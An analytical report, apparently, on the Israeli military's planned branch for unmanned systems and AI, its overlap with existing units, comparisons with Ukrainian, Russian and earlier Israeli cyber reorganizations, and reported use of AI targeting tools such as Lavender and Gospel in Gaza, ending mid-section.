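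Hezbollah's drones are the best-documented recent case of an enemy narrowing the gap with Israel, and they do not depend on AI. According to Fabian, Hezbollah builds them largely from ordinary commercial components and 3D-printed parts. The Institute for the Study of War described a slow process in which one drone finds a target, a commander approves the strike, and a pilot flies another drone into the target. It also listed AI among Israel's advantages over Hezbollah.

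Zamir may still be right about the coming years. Software that recognizes targets could guide a drone through its final approach without a pilot or a cable, which would make attacks easier to scale up. Israel would then need both better AI and defenses against AI used by others. But his warning is a forecast, and Israel already has a manpower shortage and casualties from drones.

The Defense Ministry's director general, Amir Baram, went further at the same conference, saying robots might lead all wars within ten years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons*. His ministry develops and buys the machines, so his remark is good evidence of where it intends to invest, though it does little to show what wars will be like in 2036.

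### Priorities and money in the Hoshen plan

Hoshen has three main aims: readiness for war, recovery from the last one, and building forces for future threats. Robots and autonomous systems come under the third, along with AI and space, Levaton reported. Robots are one of many priorities in the plan, which begins with people, especially worn-out conscripts, career soldiers and reservists, and with replacing damaged equipment and depleted ammunition.

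Under the plan, the IDF wanted far more robots beside its air, sea and land forces, sometimes operating independently and sometimes with soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Zamir was repeating this aim when he spoke of manned combat teams and independent missions in September.

Reports on the plan's budget give two figures, NIS 350 billion and $111 billion, which are the same sum at about 3.15 shekels to the dollar. The subheading of Levaton's article links the $111 billion to Hoshen, the five-year plan, but according to the text, the government told the IDF to plan on that amount over a decade.

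The Jerusalem Post reported that Hoshen would use half of the NIS 350 billion, about NIS 175 billion ($56 billion), perhaps because it covers five of the ten years. The newspaper said the money was for technology and for making Israel less dependent on foreign weapons, while Levaton called it the framework for building the force as a whole. The difference matters for the branch because a general military budget would also have to cover aircraft, ammunition and personnel. Neither article gives an amount for robots or AI.

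Funding is also uncertain. Cuts in American aid, the lack of an approved state budget or another war could disrupt the plan. The air force worries that it won't have enough money left for new fighter jets. The 7 October attack and the war that followed disrupted one earlier multi-year plan and prevented the next from starting.

Neither account of Hoshen mentions a new service. The existing services could have bought the robots themselves, so the plan explains Zamir's interest in the machines better than his decision to reorganize. One possible reason is that he wanted to bring wartime units into the army's formal structure. He told reserve commanders in February 2026 that he had ordered the closure of all the improvised units the IDF had set up during the war, and that the army would formally integrate those it still needed, Israel National News reported. A central branch could formally integrate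 drone and robot teams, though he did not name them.

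## Where the branch fits among existing units and offices

The IDF and the Defense Ministry already divide responsibility for robots and AI among at least ten other bodies, several of them newer than the plan for the branch. Zamir has not said which of them, if any, would hand over work to the branch. The table lists each body's starting date and parent organization. The last column is an inference from the body's published task.

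| Body | Start | Parent | Likely overlap with the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Autonomy Administration | Opened 31 December 2024, announced the next day | MAFAT, in the Defense Ministry | Large: developing AI and robots |
| Bina (AI division) | Announced December 2025 | Communications and cyber defense directorate | Large for AI, small for machines |
| Sphera (spectrum division) | Announced December 2025 | Same directorate | Moderate: drones' radio links, jamming |
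| AIDF (reserve unit) | Recruiting around the turn of 2026 | Same directorate | Small: software experts |
| Robotics unit | Undisclosed, in place by August 2026 | Technology and Logistics Directorate | Large: buying robots |
| Multidimensional Unit | About 2020 | Not stated in 2026 reports | Moderate: new weapons in combat |
| Space Brigade | Head chosen 19 October 2026 | Planning Directorate | Small |
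| "Robotics brigade" | Head chosen 19 October 2026 | Depth Command | Large |
| Anti-drone formation | Reported 13 October 2026 | Ground forces | Moderate: drones used for defense |
| Detection-and-strike battalions | Decided 9 November 2026 | Golani and Nahal brigades | Moderate: using drones and robots |

### The Defense Ministry's AI office

Zamir started the AI and Autonomy Administration when he was director general of the Israel Ministry of Defense. He said at its opening that he had seen the need for it when he took the job two years earlier. The ministry assigned the office to lead "research, development, and force build-up" in AI and autonomous systems for all the services.

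Zamir's September promise to build robotic capabilities probably also refers to force build-up. Officially, a ministry office and a military service are now both responsible for building Israel's robotic forces.

The branch and the ministry's office would probably do different parts of the work. The ministry cannot form a battalion or order soldiers to train, and the IDF does not sign the contracts for large projects. The IDF also helped found the office, and its head of planning, Maj. Gen. Eyal Harel, attended the opening. Zamir is unlikely to want the branch to replace an office he created. He also no longer runs the ministry, so he could not move the office's work to the IDF on his own authority.

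Greenberg's Defense News article called the office a "hub" and described its job more narrowly, as overseeing the development of technology, without mentioning force build-up. The article's phrase "all the military branches" referred to the services that already existed in January 2025.

The office shares MAFAT with separate administrations for unmanned aircraft, satellites and missile defense, according to CTech's *Israel will deploy units combining human fighters with autonomous tools*. The ministry therefore also divides work on AI and unmanned systems among several bodies. If the IDF wanted a drone that could navigate on its own, one administration might handle the airframe and another the navigation software. A single military customer could make such projects easier to coordinate. That is a reasonable argument for the branch, though Zamir has not made it in his reported speeches.

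### AI and radio units in the communications directorate

The IDF's main AI organization, Bina (Hebrew for "intelligence"), belongs to the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, which has built and run the military's digital systems since 2003. In December 2025 the directorate announced that it was closing Lotem, its main software unit, and reorganizing into five divisions. Bina is one of the three new divisions and is led by Brig. Gen. B. Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'* called it both a brigade and a division, probably because both words are translations of *hativa*.

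Bina took in three software units, Mamram, Shahar and Matzpen, along with a center of excellence for AI and the IDF's programming school. This list includes no unit from Military Intelligence. Ynetnews wrote that most of the military's AI units were now under Bina. CTech's *IDF unveils new AI command as Israel prepares for the next decade* put the share at "nearly all", but it drew on Ynet's reporting. Lt. Col. N., an officer in the new division, said AI already existed in many places in the IDF, according to The Jerusalem Post.

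Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions* reported that the army brought these units together to train its language models in one place, partly to protect the data and partly because training is expensive. By then the army had three times as many graphics processors, the chips used for this training, as on the eve of the 7 October attack. If the new branch trained its own large models, it would have to duplicate some of that equipment. It would make more sense for the branch to get those models from Bina and concentrate on software that runs aboard the machines, but Zamir has not specified this division of work.

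This division would also be hard to maintain. Software aboard a drone can search its video for targets, while other software puts the same video on a commander's digital map, which is Bina's job. Globes also described a new job, the "AI scientist", for soldiers who will analyze data in field divisions and brigades and advise their commanders. If the branch sends its own drone specialists to the same brigades, a commander will have two sets of technical advisers from different organizations.

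Sphera, the spectrum division, handles long-range communications and electronic warfare. Ynetnews reported that its Spectrum Warfare Center brought down about a quarter of the drones launched at Israel over two years. Jamming meant for the enemy can also cut the radio links that the IDF's own drones need, so someone has to decide whether jamming or drone operations take priority at a given place and time. With a separate branch, the jammers and the drones could belong to different organizations.

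The directorate's third new division handles strategy, policy, force-building and relations with the defense industry. Ynetnews called it the "Manpower Building Division", which is probably a mistranslation, since *koach* means force and manpower is *koach adam*. The division gives the directorate its own staff for planning new digital capabilities, and the branch would have to work with the directorate whenever a robot needed a network.

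Under the directorate's new model, each division manages everything in its own field. That model suits cyber defense or radio better than unmanned systems, since one drone may need AI from Bina and a radio link from Sphera. In November, The Yeshiva World listed the branch alongside these two divisions but placed only the divisions inside the directorate, which is modest evidence that Bina and Sphera will stay there.

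The same directorate is recruiting for AIDF, a reserve unit for experts from Israeli technology companies. Lt. Col. N., who leads its creation, told The Jerusalem Post that it would have about 100 positions at first. It is meant to work across the services and start software projects in units that have no developers of their own.

The projects N. described include a program that builds scenarios for headquarters exercises and an early attempt to find suppliers and check price estimates before the army makes a purchase. Neither involves robots, although the second could help whoever buys them. AIDF and the branch overlap mainly in their need for experienced engineers.

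### The army's robot buyers and its test unit

A robotics unit in the Technology and Logistics Directorate looks like the easiest body to move into the branch. The Jerusalem Post, citing Walla's account of the August force-building meeting, reported that the unit had been told to increase its purchases and work with the Defense Ministry to develop robots faster. Zamir argued for a new branch at the same meeting, but the Post did not report that the unit would join it.

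The directorate could reasonably argue for keeping the unit. Robots need batteries, spare parts and repairs, much like the army's other vehicles, and the directorate, as a logistics organization, already has the depots and mechanics. The branch could choose which robots to buy and leave their upkeep to the directorate. The merger would then be less complete than some of the September headlines suggested.

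The Multidimensional Unit is a combat unit that combines advanced weapons. According to the same report, Zamir decided to keep and expand it so that it could be a "technological engine for the entire IDF". One might expect the new branch to have a similar role. The two could work well together, since a combat unit can try out a new drone under fire and report what went wrong, while a branch can buy the drone in quantity and train thousands of people to use it. Alternatively, the unit could become the core of the branch. The August report does not directly support either arrangement, but it shows that Zamir was investing in existing units while he planned the new branch.

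### The Space Brigade

The Space Brigade has little to do with ground robots. Zamir has treated space as a separate field, although satellites are also unmanned. The brigade is more useful as an example of how the IDF creates a headquarters for technology that several organizations already use.

Walla reported that the decision to create the branch came after years of disputes over authority and was followed by a contest over who would be its first commander. The air force seemed to have the advantage, but Walla later reported that the job went to the head of Unit 9900, Military Intelligence's satellite unit.

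According to Blizovsky, the plan in September was for the brigade to build up space capabilities while the air force, Military Intelligence and the communications directorate continued to operate them for the time being. Under the October announcement, Ben Kimon reported, the brigade would also coordinate how the IDF uses its space systems and lead professional training. Either its role grew within a month or the earlier account was incomplete.

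The IDF could start the branch in the same way, as a headquarters that plans and sets standards while the existing services keep their drones. This would fit Zamir's comment that the navy would take in new autonomous equipment for itself. It would also be the easiest way to open by Hanukkah, since few soldiers would have to move. Arguments over authority could continue long after the branch opens. The IDF took years to settle similar arguments over satellites. Drones and ground robots are already in all three services and in much smaller units, so more commanders could lose authority over equipment they now control.

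### What the "robotics brigade" is

The "robotics brigade" is the body most easily confused with the branch. Ben Kimon reported in Hebrew that Brig. Gen. Y. was chosen at Zamir's appointments meeting on 19 October to lead the brigade. The branch was due to open within two months and had no publicly named commander, so a reader could reasonably take the brigade for the branch under another name.

The new *hativa* is almost certainly not the branch. It belongs to the Depth Command, whereas a *zroa* such as the navy is not part of another operational headquarters. The *hativa*'s title covers robotics but not AI. Sky News Arabia also reported that efforts to create the branch were still under way in December. Zamir had no commander to announce, as he would have if the October appointments had settled the matter.

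NEWSru.co.il also placed the robotics brigade in the Depth Command. This is weak confirmation, because its report appeared the same morning as Ben Kimon's and probably relied on the same IDF announcement. Neither report mentioned a connection between the brigade and the branch.

The brigade's scope is less clear. Ben Kimon wrote that the IDF was creating it to concentrate robotics work "within the framework of the Depth Command". The Hebrew can mean that the brigade will gather the robotics work the Depth Command already does, or that it will gather the IDF's robotics work in general. On the first reading, the brigade is a specialist department for missions far from Israel's borders and would be one of the branch's customers. On the second, the IDF would be giving the brigade and the branch much the same job within two months.

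The first reading is more likely because it does not require Zamir to contradict his September speech. The brigade could still move into the branch later. The IDF has spoken of turning the Space Brigade into a service one day, so a small *hativa* can be a first step toward a larger body. For robotics, though, Zamir had already announced the larger body, and neither October report mentions a plan to combine the brigade and the branch.

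On 22 November, the Hebrew site of Israel National News presented footage from the broadcaster Kan of what it called the IDF's robotics unit. Its soldiers use joysticks and screens, several kilometers behind the front, to demolish buildings, kill militants and scan enemy territory. The site reported that more and more of the robots were going into action in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank, but did not say which part of the military the unit belongs to.

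All three places are inside or next to Israel's borders, where the regional commands are in charge, so the unit is probably not the Depth Command's new brigade. It could be the Technology and Logistics Directorate's robotics unit, if that unit operates robots as well as buying them, or a field unit that has not appeared under this name before.

### New infantry battalions and defense against drones

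On 9 November Zamir decided to form two "detection and strike" battalions, the 11th (Alon) in the Golani Brigade and the 935th (Nofech) in the Nahal Brigade. The Jerusalem Post reported that the ground forces and the Manpower Directorate were leading the work and had not settled the details. It did not mention any role for the branch.

Zamir decided to put these battalions in infantry brigades two months after announcing the branch. He could have put them in the branch to bring all drone units under one commander. His choice suggests that he expects ordinary combat formations to have their own soldiers operating drones and robots. The branch could still train and equip them. The battalions will also have surveillance systems and precision munitions, so unmanned systems are only part of their work.

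The ground forces are also building a formation to counter low-flying drones, an initiative of their commander, Maj. Gen. Nadav Lotan. It will start with five battalions that already guard the borders with Egypt and Jordan and the barrier around the West Bank, and will continue to do so. A sixth battalion, for tactical air defense, was created during the war, NEWSru.co.il reported, citing Walla. The reasons for the formation include Hezbollah's fiber-optic drones and smugglers who fly weapons and drugs over the southern and eastern borders.

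NEWSru.co.il called this formation a *rod voisk*, the same term it had used for Zamir's branch in September, but the two differ in standing. The anti-drone formation is a corps inside the ground forces, built largely from existing battalions, and its commander would answer to Lotan.

Its work still overlaps with the branch's, because one way to stop a drone is with another drone. The Jerusalem Post reported that the formation would have a drone school for defensive missions. The newspaper also expected Military Intelligence, which already flies drones to gather information, to help with combat methods, training and purchasing decisions. If the branch trains drone operators too, the IDF could have two schools teaching many of the same skills. Sphera also jams enemy drones, but jamming cannot stop fiber-optic ones, so the ground forces have good reason to want their own defense.

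### One ground robot, from request to combat

Suppose an infantry company in southern Lebanon wants a small ground robot to enter houses ahead of its soldiers and look for explosives. The table shows which real bodies would be responsible at each step of this hypothetical case, and what the IDF and the ministry have not disclosed.

| Step | Known responsibility | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | The General Staff sets priorities for building the force | Who writes the requirements for a ground robot |
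| Development | The AI and Autonomy Administration leads research and development | Who decides that the robot is ready for soldiers |
| Purchase | The Defense Ministry signs large contracts, and the army's robotics unit has orders to buy more | Who picks the model and number, and whose budget pays |
| Training | The ground forces train the infantry | Who trains robot operators and writes their methods |
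| Use | A regional command, through its field formations | Whether the branch would send operators of its own |

The company's request would first have to become a written requirement, with a weight, a range and a price. The ground forces are most likely to write it, since they equip the infantry, but this is an inference. The branch could write it instead. According to Ben Kimon, the Space Brigade will bring together operational needs, technology and long-term planning for satellites, and the branch could do the same for robots.

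Development is the most clearly assigned responsibility. The ministry's AI office leads it and can draw on engineers from the IDF, universities and companies, and the army's robotics unit has orders to help speed it up. An officer must then decide whether a robot works well enough to send soldiers in behind it. If the branch makes that decision instead of the developers, who would be judging their own product, the infantry gets a second opinion from people who know the technology.

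How the branch would buy equipment is less clear. The Jerusalem Post reported the order to the robotics unit but didn't explain whether the unit has its own budget or sends its requests to the ministry. Unless the branch has its own budget, it would have to persuade other organizations to buy a thousand robots instead of ordering them itself.

Someone then has to teach the soldiers how to drive the robot and when not to trust it. Its camera may miss a wire under a carpet, for example. The Golani and Nahal brigades could each work out their own rules, which would be quick, but they might repeat each other's mistakes. A common course run by the branch would probably be better, although the instructors would need recent combat experience.

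Regional commands already control the fighting in which such robots take part. The Jerusalem Post reported that Zamir visited Northern Command and its 91st Division on 4 November and said more soldiers were engaging Hezbollah alongside robots. In the example, the company commander would decide when to send the robot in. An operator from the branch would have to be under that commander's orders for the length of the mission, much as an attached engineer would be.

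The branch would meet the least resistance in training and in writing requirements, because no organization has publicly claimed either task for ground robots. Other organizations are already responsible for development and purchasing, and the main one is outside the IDF. This is an inference from the published tasks, and undisclosed orders could divide the work differently.

The robot will also need changes after soldiers receive it. If its software keeps mistaking furniture for bombs, they could complain to the unit that bought it, the ministry office that led its development, or the branch. The manufacturer can fix the fault only if one of those three bodies has the authority to order the change and the money to pay for it.

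## What earlier separate forces for drones and cyber show

Ukraine and Russia have each created a separate force for unmanned systems since 2024. The IDF announced a separate service for cyber warfare in 2015 and gave up on it two years later. These cases are the best guide to what the new branch might gain or lose by being separate from the existing services, although none matches it closely.

### The arguments

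The first argument for a separate force is that it would have its own budget. An infantry commander has to weigh drones against ammunition, armored vehicles and spare parts, and may reasonably put those first. The head of a drone service would have money for drones alone and could argue for more at the General Staff. Meir Elran and Gabi Siboni of the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli research institute, made this argument for cyber in July 2015. They wrote in INSS's *Establishing an IDF Cyber Command* that a new command could compete for resources and plan the field's development over many years.

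A separate force can also offer specialists a career in their own field. A sergeant who flies drones well in an infantry battalion may have to lead infantry to get promoted, and the army then loses a good pilot. A separate force could set common standards for batteries, controllers and map software, so that a crew sent to another brigade could start work on the first day.

The first argument against a new service is that it could duplicate instructors and repair crews. Infantry units will probably keep some drones whatever happens, and will need their own.

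Separation from the fighting units matters more in combat. When a company under fire needs a drone within minutes, its commander can order one if the crew belongs to the same battalion. If the crew belongs to another service, the request may have to go up one chain of command and down another, and the crew may have other priorities. The existing services also have reason to resist a new branch, since they stand to lose people, money and prestige to it.

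### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale invasion. Many brigades already had drone units. Zelensky wanted dedicated posts and units for drones, better training, and a system for collecting what the crews had learned.

The force makes up 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and is credited with 35 percent of hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. If those figures are right, its members average about 21 times as many hits per person as the rest of the military. That ratio is weak evidence of the value of a separate force, because the rest of the military includes cooks, medics and mechanics, who don't attack targets. A comparison with drone crews in ordinary brigades would be fairer, but the two percentages don't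 show those crews' results separately.

Those other crews carry out many of the drone strikes. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). If both percentages describe the same total, which is uncertain, drone units outside the separate force carry out nearly two thirds of all drone strikes.

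The Ukrainian military verifies its own claims. The force's commander, Robert Brovdi, says that its pilots count only losses verified in Delta, a military data system, and that the real toll must therefore be higher (Mukhina, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, 2026). By that count, the force killed or wounded 2,699 Russian infantry in the first five days of October 2026, about 540 a day. It later claimed a daily record of 875 (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record, Striking 875 Russian Personnel*, 2026).

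A check in Delta is more reliable than a pilot's word, but the checkers belong to the same military as the pilots. Brovdi may be right that some hits go unrecorded. The count can also be too high, for instance if two crews report the same wounded soldier. The figures are reasonable evidence that the force is very active, but much weaker evidence of exactly how much it achieves.

#### A second drone organization

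In October 2026 Ukraine's Ground Forces presented their own drone organization, the Drone Forces. Col. Andriy Ostapenko, who runs it, described it in VolynPost's *У Сухопутних військах створили Дронові сили* (2026) as an internal brand covering the drone units of ordinary brigades and corps, along with ground robots. The organization is not a separate branch. Ostapenko's directorate recruits soldiers, trains subordinate units and develops the Ground Forces' unmanned systems.

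Ostapenko denied that it duplicates or competes with the Unmanned Systems Forces, and said it works for the ordinary combat units. The division makes sense in principle, but a separate drone force also has to recruit and train people, so Ukraine now has two organizations looking for many of the same recruits.

The two forces also publish figures that are hard to reconcile. The Ground Forces' system uses drones to achieve up to 80 percent of hits on enemy personnel and provides 70 percent of reconnaissance, according to Ukrinform's *У Сухопутних військах ЗСУ створили Дронові сили* (2026). That 80 percent and the separate force's 35 percent cannot be shares of the same total. The first figure covers only personnel, and may describe how often the Ground Forces' own hits come from drones. Ordinary units also report impressive figures, which complicates any argument for a separate Israeli force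 based on the Ukrainian numbers.

#### Who commands the crews at the front

Ukraine has also had the kind of dispute over command that critics of separate forces would expect, with some people wanting to put the Unmanned Systems Forces' units under the corps commanders responsible for each part of the front. On 6 December 2026 the commander-in-chief, Lt. Gen. Mykhailo Drapatyi, said he supported unified command in principle but would keep the existing system, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026). He acknowledged misunderstandings over whether units were doing their tasks in particular areas, and said the military had resolved them.

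This evidence is mixed. The separate chain of command caused friction, and more than two years after the force's creation its commander-in-chief still had to defend the arrangement. But he judged that changing it abruptly would do more harm than good, which suggests it works tolerably well.

Drapatyi was speaking about another new body, a permanent command for strikes deep inside Russia. It will replace a temporary joint center without changing the composition of the Unmanned Systems Forces. 24 Kanal's *Зеленский внес в Раду неотложный законопроект о деятельности нового командования ВСУ* (2026) reported that Zelensky sent parliament an urgent bill on the command on 30 November. Drapatyi thought one advantage was that staff would hold permanent positions and no longer worry about who might replace them. That supports the career argument, but for a planning staff rather than a whole service.

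### Russia's version

Russia's defense minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a similar branch in December 2024, and an officer declared it established in November 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). President Vladimir Putin named Denis Lyamin as its commander on 5 August 2026, according to a Reuters report in Emarat Al Youm, *بوتين يعين قائداً لقوات المنظومات المسيرة الروسية الجديدة* (2026). The branch's aims include central command, central supply and common tactics.

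In practice, regional commanders seem to keep much of the control. Ireneusz Kulesza, a Polish reserve colonel whose analysis Militarnyi relied on, identified which commands eight drone brigades report to. Six belong to military districts or the airborne forces and work with regional groupings at the front, while only two are in the central reserve. This arrangement resembles the IDF's, in which the ground forces prepare units for regional commands to use.

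Russia has also kept drones in its ordinary units. In November 2026 a deputy defense minister, Viktor Goremykin, said all combined-arms formations now had drone units, according to the state outlet RT's *Минобороны* (2026). Belousov has said the new troops are three times as effective as conventional units, according to Sputnik's *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026). Sputnik is also state media and Belousov launched the branch, so his claim deserves little weight.

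Better evidence comes from Rubicon, a Russian drone center that Belousov formed in August 2024. It combines research, procurement, training and combat in one organization. Rubicon grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 in 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) calls it one of the Russian military's most important recent developments, but finds that the rapid growth caused friction, lowered the quality of recruits and strained support for units at the front.

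An elite unit can choose its people, while a service that supplies the whole military has to take many more. Rubicon is a warning that the branch may have to be less selective if Zamir wants it to grow quickly.

### The cyber command that the IDF dropped

The closest Israeli precedent began on 15 June 2015, when the chief of staff, Lt. Gen. Gadi Eisenkot, decided to unite the military's cyber units. At the time, Military Intelligence handled attack and intelligence collection, mostly through its Unit 8200, and the communications directorate handled defense. The new body would recruit, train and run its own specialists, and serve the rest of the IDF much as the air force does, according to Al-Monitor's *IDF to unify cyber warfare units* (2015). For example, if the army planned a secret raid, cyber officers would join the planning.

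The announcement resembles Zamir's in several ways.

| | Cyber command, June 2015 | Branch for unmanned systems and AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Historic proportions" (an unnamed senior officer) | A historic reorganization (Zamir) |
| Time allowed | Two years | About three months |
| Commander's rank | Major general in some reports, undecided in another | Undisclosed |
| Defense minister's approval | Required | Not mentioned in the speech |
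| Where existing units were | Mainly two directorates | All three services and several directorates |

A senior officer told Ynet in 2015 that the IDF had also not decided whether the new body would bring all cyber units together in one place. Ginsburg, in *Army to establish unified cyber corps*, expected infighting over funds and prestige. The IDF planned to set up the body inside both directorates in parallel before choosing one, which Ginsburg took as an acknowledgement of that rivalry.

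By January 2017 the IDF had postponed the plan. SpaceWatchME (2017) reported that senior commanders worried that a separate command could weaken efforts to build cyber capabilities into the whole military, and that the field was changing too fast. Israel National News reported that the IDF still intended to have an independent cyber division in four years. In May 2017 the IDF formally abandoned the unified command.

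The senior officer who briefed reporters that month did not explain exactly why. Gross wrote in *Army beefs up cyber-defense unit* that, according to Hebrew media, senior intelligence officers had opposed moving Unit 8200. That is plausible, since Military Intelligence would have lost one of its most admired units. The officer said budget limits had made the strengthened cyber defense unit smaller than planned, but he did not give this as the reason for dropping the command.

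Attack and collection stayed with Unit 8200, and the communications directorate got a stronger defense organization with authority to act against attackers. That organization became the Cyberspace Defense Division in 2018. When the IDF reorganized the directorate in December 2025, the division was still part of it, according to The Times of Israel's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate*.

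The branch could meet the same resistance, especially over AI. Its AI role looks more exposed than its role in unmanned systems because every part of the military is supposed to use AI, as with cyber. Bina, the IDF's AI division, also sits in the directorate that kept cyber defense. Moving Bina to the new branch would directly repeat the 2015 plan, but Zamir has not proposed this.

### Space, and the American alternative

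The IDF is moving more slowly on space. The Space Brigade starts as a staff body, and Zamir plans to make it a command under a major general later. This lets the staff work out what the IDF needs, and who should do it, before anyone has to give up a unit. The work may well grow enough to justify a command, since the Defense Ministry's space chief, Avi Berger, said on 2 December that Israel would deploy hundreds of satellites over the next few years, The Jerusalem Post reported.

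But a promise of later independence can lapse. The IDF made a similar promise for cyber in January 2017 and dropped the unified command within about four months, under the same chief of staff. The unmanned branch is already called a service, so it avoids that risk but is likely to face arguments over authority sooner.

The US Army has mostly spread drones across existing formations. In April 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told it to put unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026. A year earlier the White House had opposed a proposal in Congress for an army drone corps, arguing that the corps would make soldiers too specialized and reduce flexibility.

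The U.S. Army's example also shows that a career path does not require a separate service. From October 2026, enlisted soldiers can spend their careers in space operations inside the army, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces new Space Operations Branch*. "Branch" here means a professional field, closer to an Israeli *heil* than a *zroa*. The robotics and drone corps that Walla reported in June 2026 could have given Israeli drone operators much the same career path. A full service mainly adds its own budget and, if its commander is a major general, a place on the General Staff.

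### Where the comparisons break down

Ukraine and Russia are fighting along a front of roughly a thousand kilometers, and both use huge numbers of small drones. Ukraine relies on them partly because it has too few aircraft and artillery shells. Israel has a powerful air force that already flies large drones and can usually strike targets in Gaza and Lebanon. Even if Ukraine's drone force accounts for 35 percent of its military's hits, an Israeli service of the same relative size would probably account for a much smaller share.

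Staffing differs too. Ukraine built its drone force from a military that had already expanded for a long war and had many experienced drone crews. The IDF is short of soldiers, so each person who joins the branch may leave a gap elsewhere.

The cyber case is also an imperfect comparison. Eisenkot's plan depended largely on moving one famous unit that belonged to a powerful organization, while Israel's drones and robots are spread across many units. That could make the new branch easier to start, because no single organization can block it, or harder to complete. The IDF was also trying to cut costs in 2017, but the government has since told it to plan for much higher spending over the next decade.

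None of these bodies was set up to be responsible for both unmanned systems and AI across a whole military. The Ukrainian and Russian forces are therefore evidence only about unmanned systems. The closest precedent for AI is cyber, which the IDF left divided between two directorates.

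## AI software in Israel's recent wars

The IDF has used data-analysis software to help find bombing targets since at least 2021, five years before Zamir announced the new AI branch. Intelligence analysts use the best-known programs, Gospel and Lavender, and Zamir has not said the branch will take over either one. Their use is still the best public evidence of how Israeli soldiers work with AI in wartime and how closely they check its output.

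Much of that evidence is disputed. Journalists have relied mostly on soldiers who spoke anonymously. The IDF has published its rules but no figures on how well the software or the people checking it performed.

### From surveillance data to a proposed target

The process starts with records that intelligence units already hold. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) lists satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, enemy documents and public information. One man may appear as a phone number in an intercepted call, a face in a drone video and a nickname in a captured document. The software first has to match the records that refer to the same person.

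The software can then rank people or places so that analysts know where to look. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 and Local Call, reported that the Lavender system learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then searched the rest of Gaza's population for people with similar features. Being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise a person's rating. The ratings ran from 1 to 100, Fortune (2024) reported. Officers chose a cutoff, and anyone above it became a suspect.

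Features like these are weak evidence, because families who flee bombing also change addresses often, and relatives share phones. A model trained on prewar data would probably make more mistakes once the war had changed daily life across Gaza.

People review the results at several points. The table shows who is responsible for each step under the IDF's published rules.

| Step | What software can do | Who is responsible |
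|---|---|---|
| Joining records | Link data from different sources | Analysts, who assess and categorize the sources |
| Drawing attention to a person or building | Produce a suggestion or rating | An analyst, who must examine the basis for it |
| Identifying a target | Supply supporting data | The analyst, with approval from an authorized intelligence officer |
| Planning the strike | Help estimate civilian harm | Officers from several professions |
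| Deciding to strike | Nothing | An operational commander |

Officially, at least three people must agree before a strike. This rule gives more protection if they look at different evidence. If the analyst accepts a rating without opening the records behind it, the intelligence officer trusts the analyst, and the commander relies on their two approvals, then all three approvals rest on the same rating.

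### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Human Rights Watch (2024) distinguished four Israeli tools in its questions and answers, though press reports often treat them as a single system. It also described the four in *Gaza*, a shorter article from the same month.

| Tool | What it covers | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Hebrew *Habsora*) | Buildings and other structures | A list of possible targets |
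| Lavender | People in Gaza | A rating of suspected links to an armed group |
| "Where's Daddy?" | People already marked as targets | An alert when one reaches a place, often the family home |
| Evacuation monitor | Areas that the IDF has ordered residents to leave | An estimate, from mobile phones, of how many have left |

Gospel became widely known in November 2023, when +972 reported that it generated targets "almost automatically". A headline in The Conversation gave a figure of 100 targets a day. At that rate, Gospel would have produced 3,500 targets in the first 35 days of the war. According to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), the IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in that time. Either Gospel had become much faster or, more likely, many targets came from older lists and other sources.

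Officers used "Where's Daddy?" to decide when to strike people they had already marked, not to judge whether someone was a militant. Democracy Now!, introducing an interview with Abraham, said it was designed to help the military strike people while they were at home at night with their families. People are easier to find at home because intelligence agencies can link an address to a name, but a strike there is also the most likely to kill relatives.

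An error in one tool could carry over to another. If Lavender marked the wrong man, the tracking tool would still correctly report that he had come home, which would seem to confirm that he was the right target.

### The 2024 investigation

Abraham's investigation, published on 3 April 2024, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mostly of low rank. This is the number marked, not the number the IDF bombed or killed.

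By their account, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 percent were linked to Hamas. It then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen each person. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), one officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, before authorizing a bombing.

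At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with almost six years at 20 minutes a name. But the 20-second figure comes from one officer's recollection of his own habits, so it is weak evidence for how long the average check took.

Abraham's sources also said the army had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant. It had on several occasions authorized the killing of more than 100 civilians to kill a single senior commander, according to the text of the investigation in the AI Incident Database.

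These limits depended on estimates that software helped to make. The software started with the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that had left. If half the neighborhood had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. But a family usually leaves together, so the real number was more likely to be ten or zero. When the tracking tool showed that the father was at home, ten was the better guess. An officer with a limit of five could then have approved a strike that was likely to kill ten people.

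Human Rights Watch questioned whether data from phone masts was accurate enough for military decisions of this kind. If a phone runs out of power or loses its network, its owner may seem to have left the area.

Fortune could not verify Abraham's account when it appeared. The account is more credible because it was detailed, came from several sources and included facts that reflected badly on them. Its main weakness is that outsiders cannot see the sample behind the 90 percent figure.

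### What a 90 percent success rate can mean

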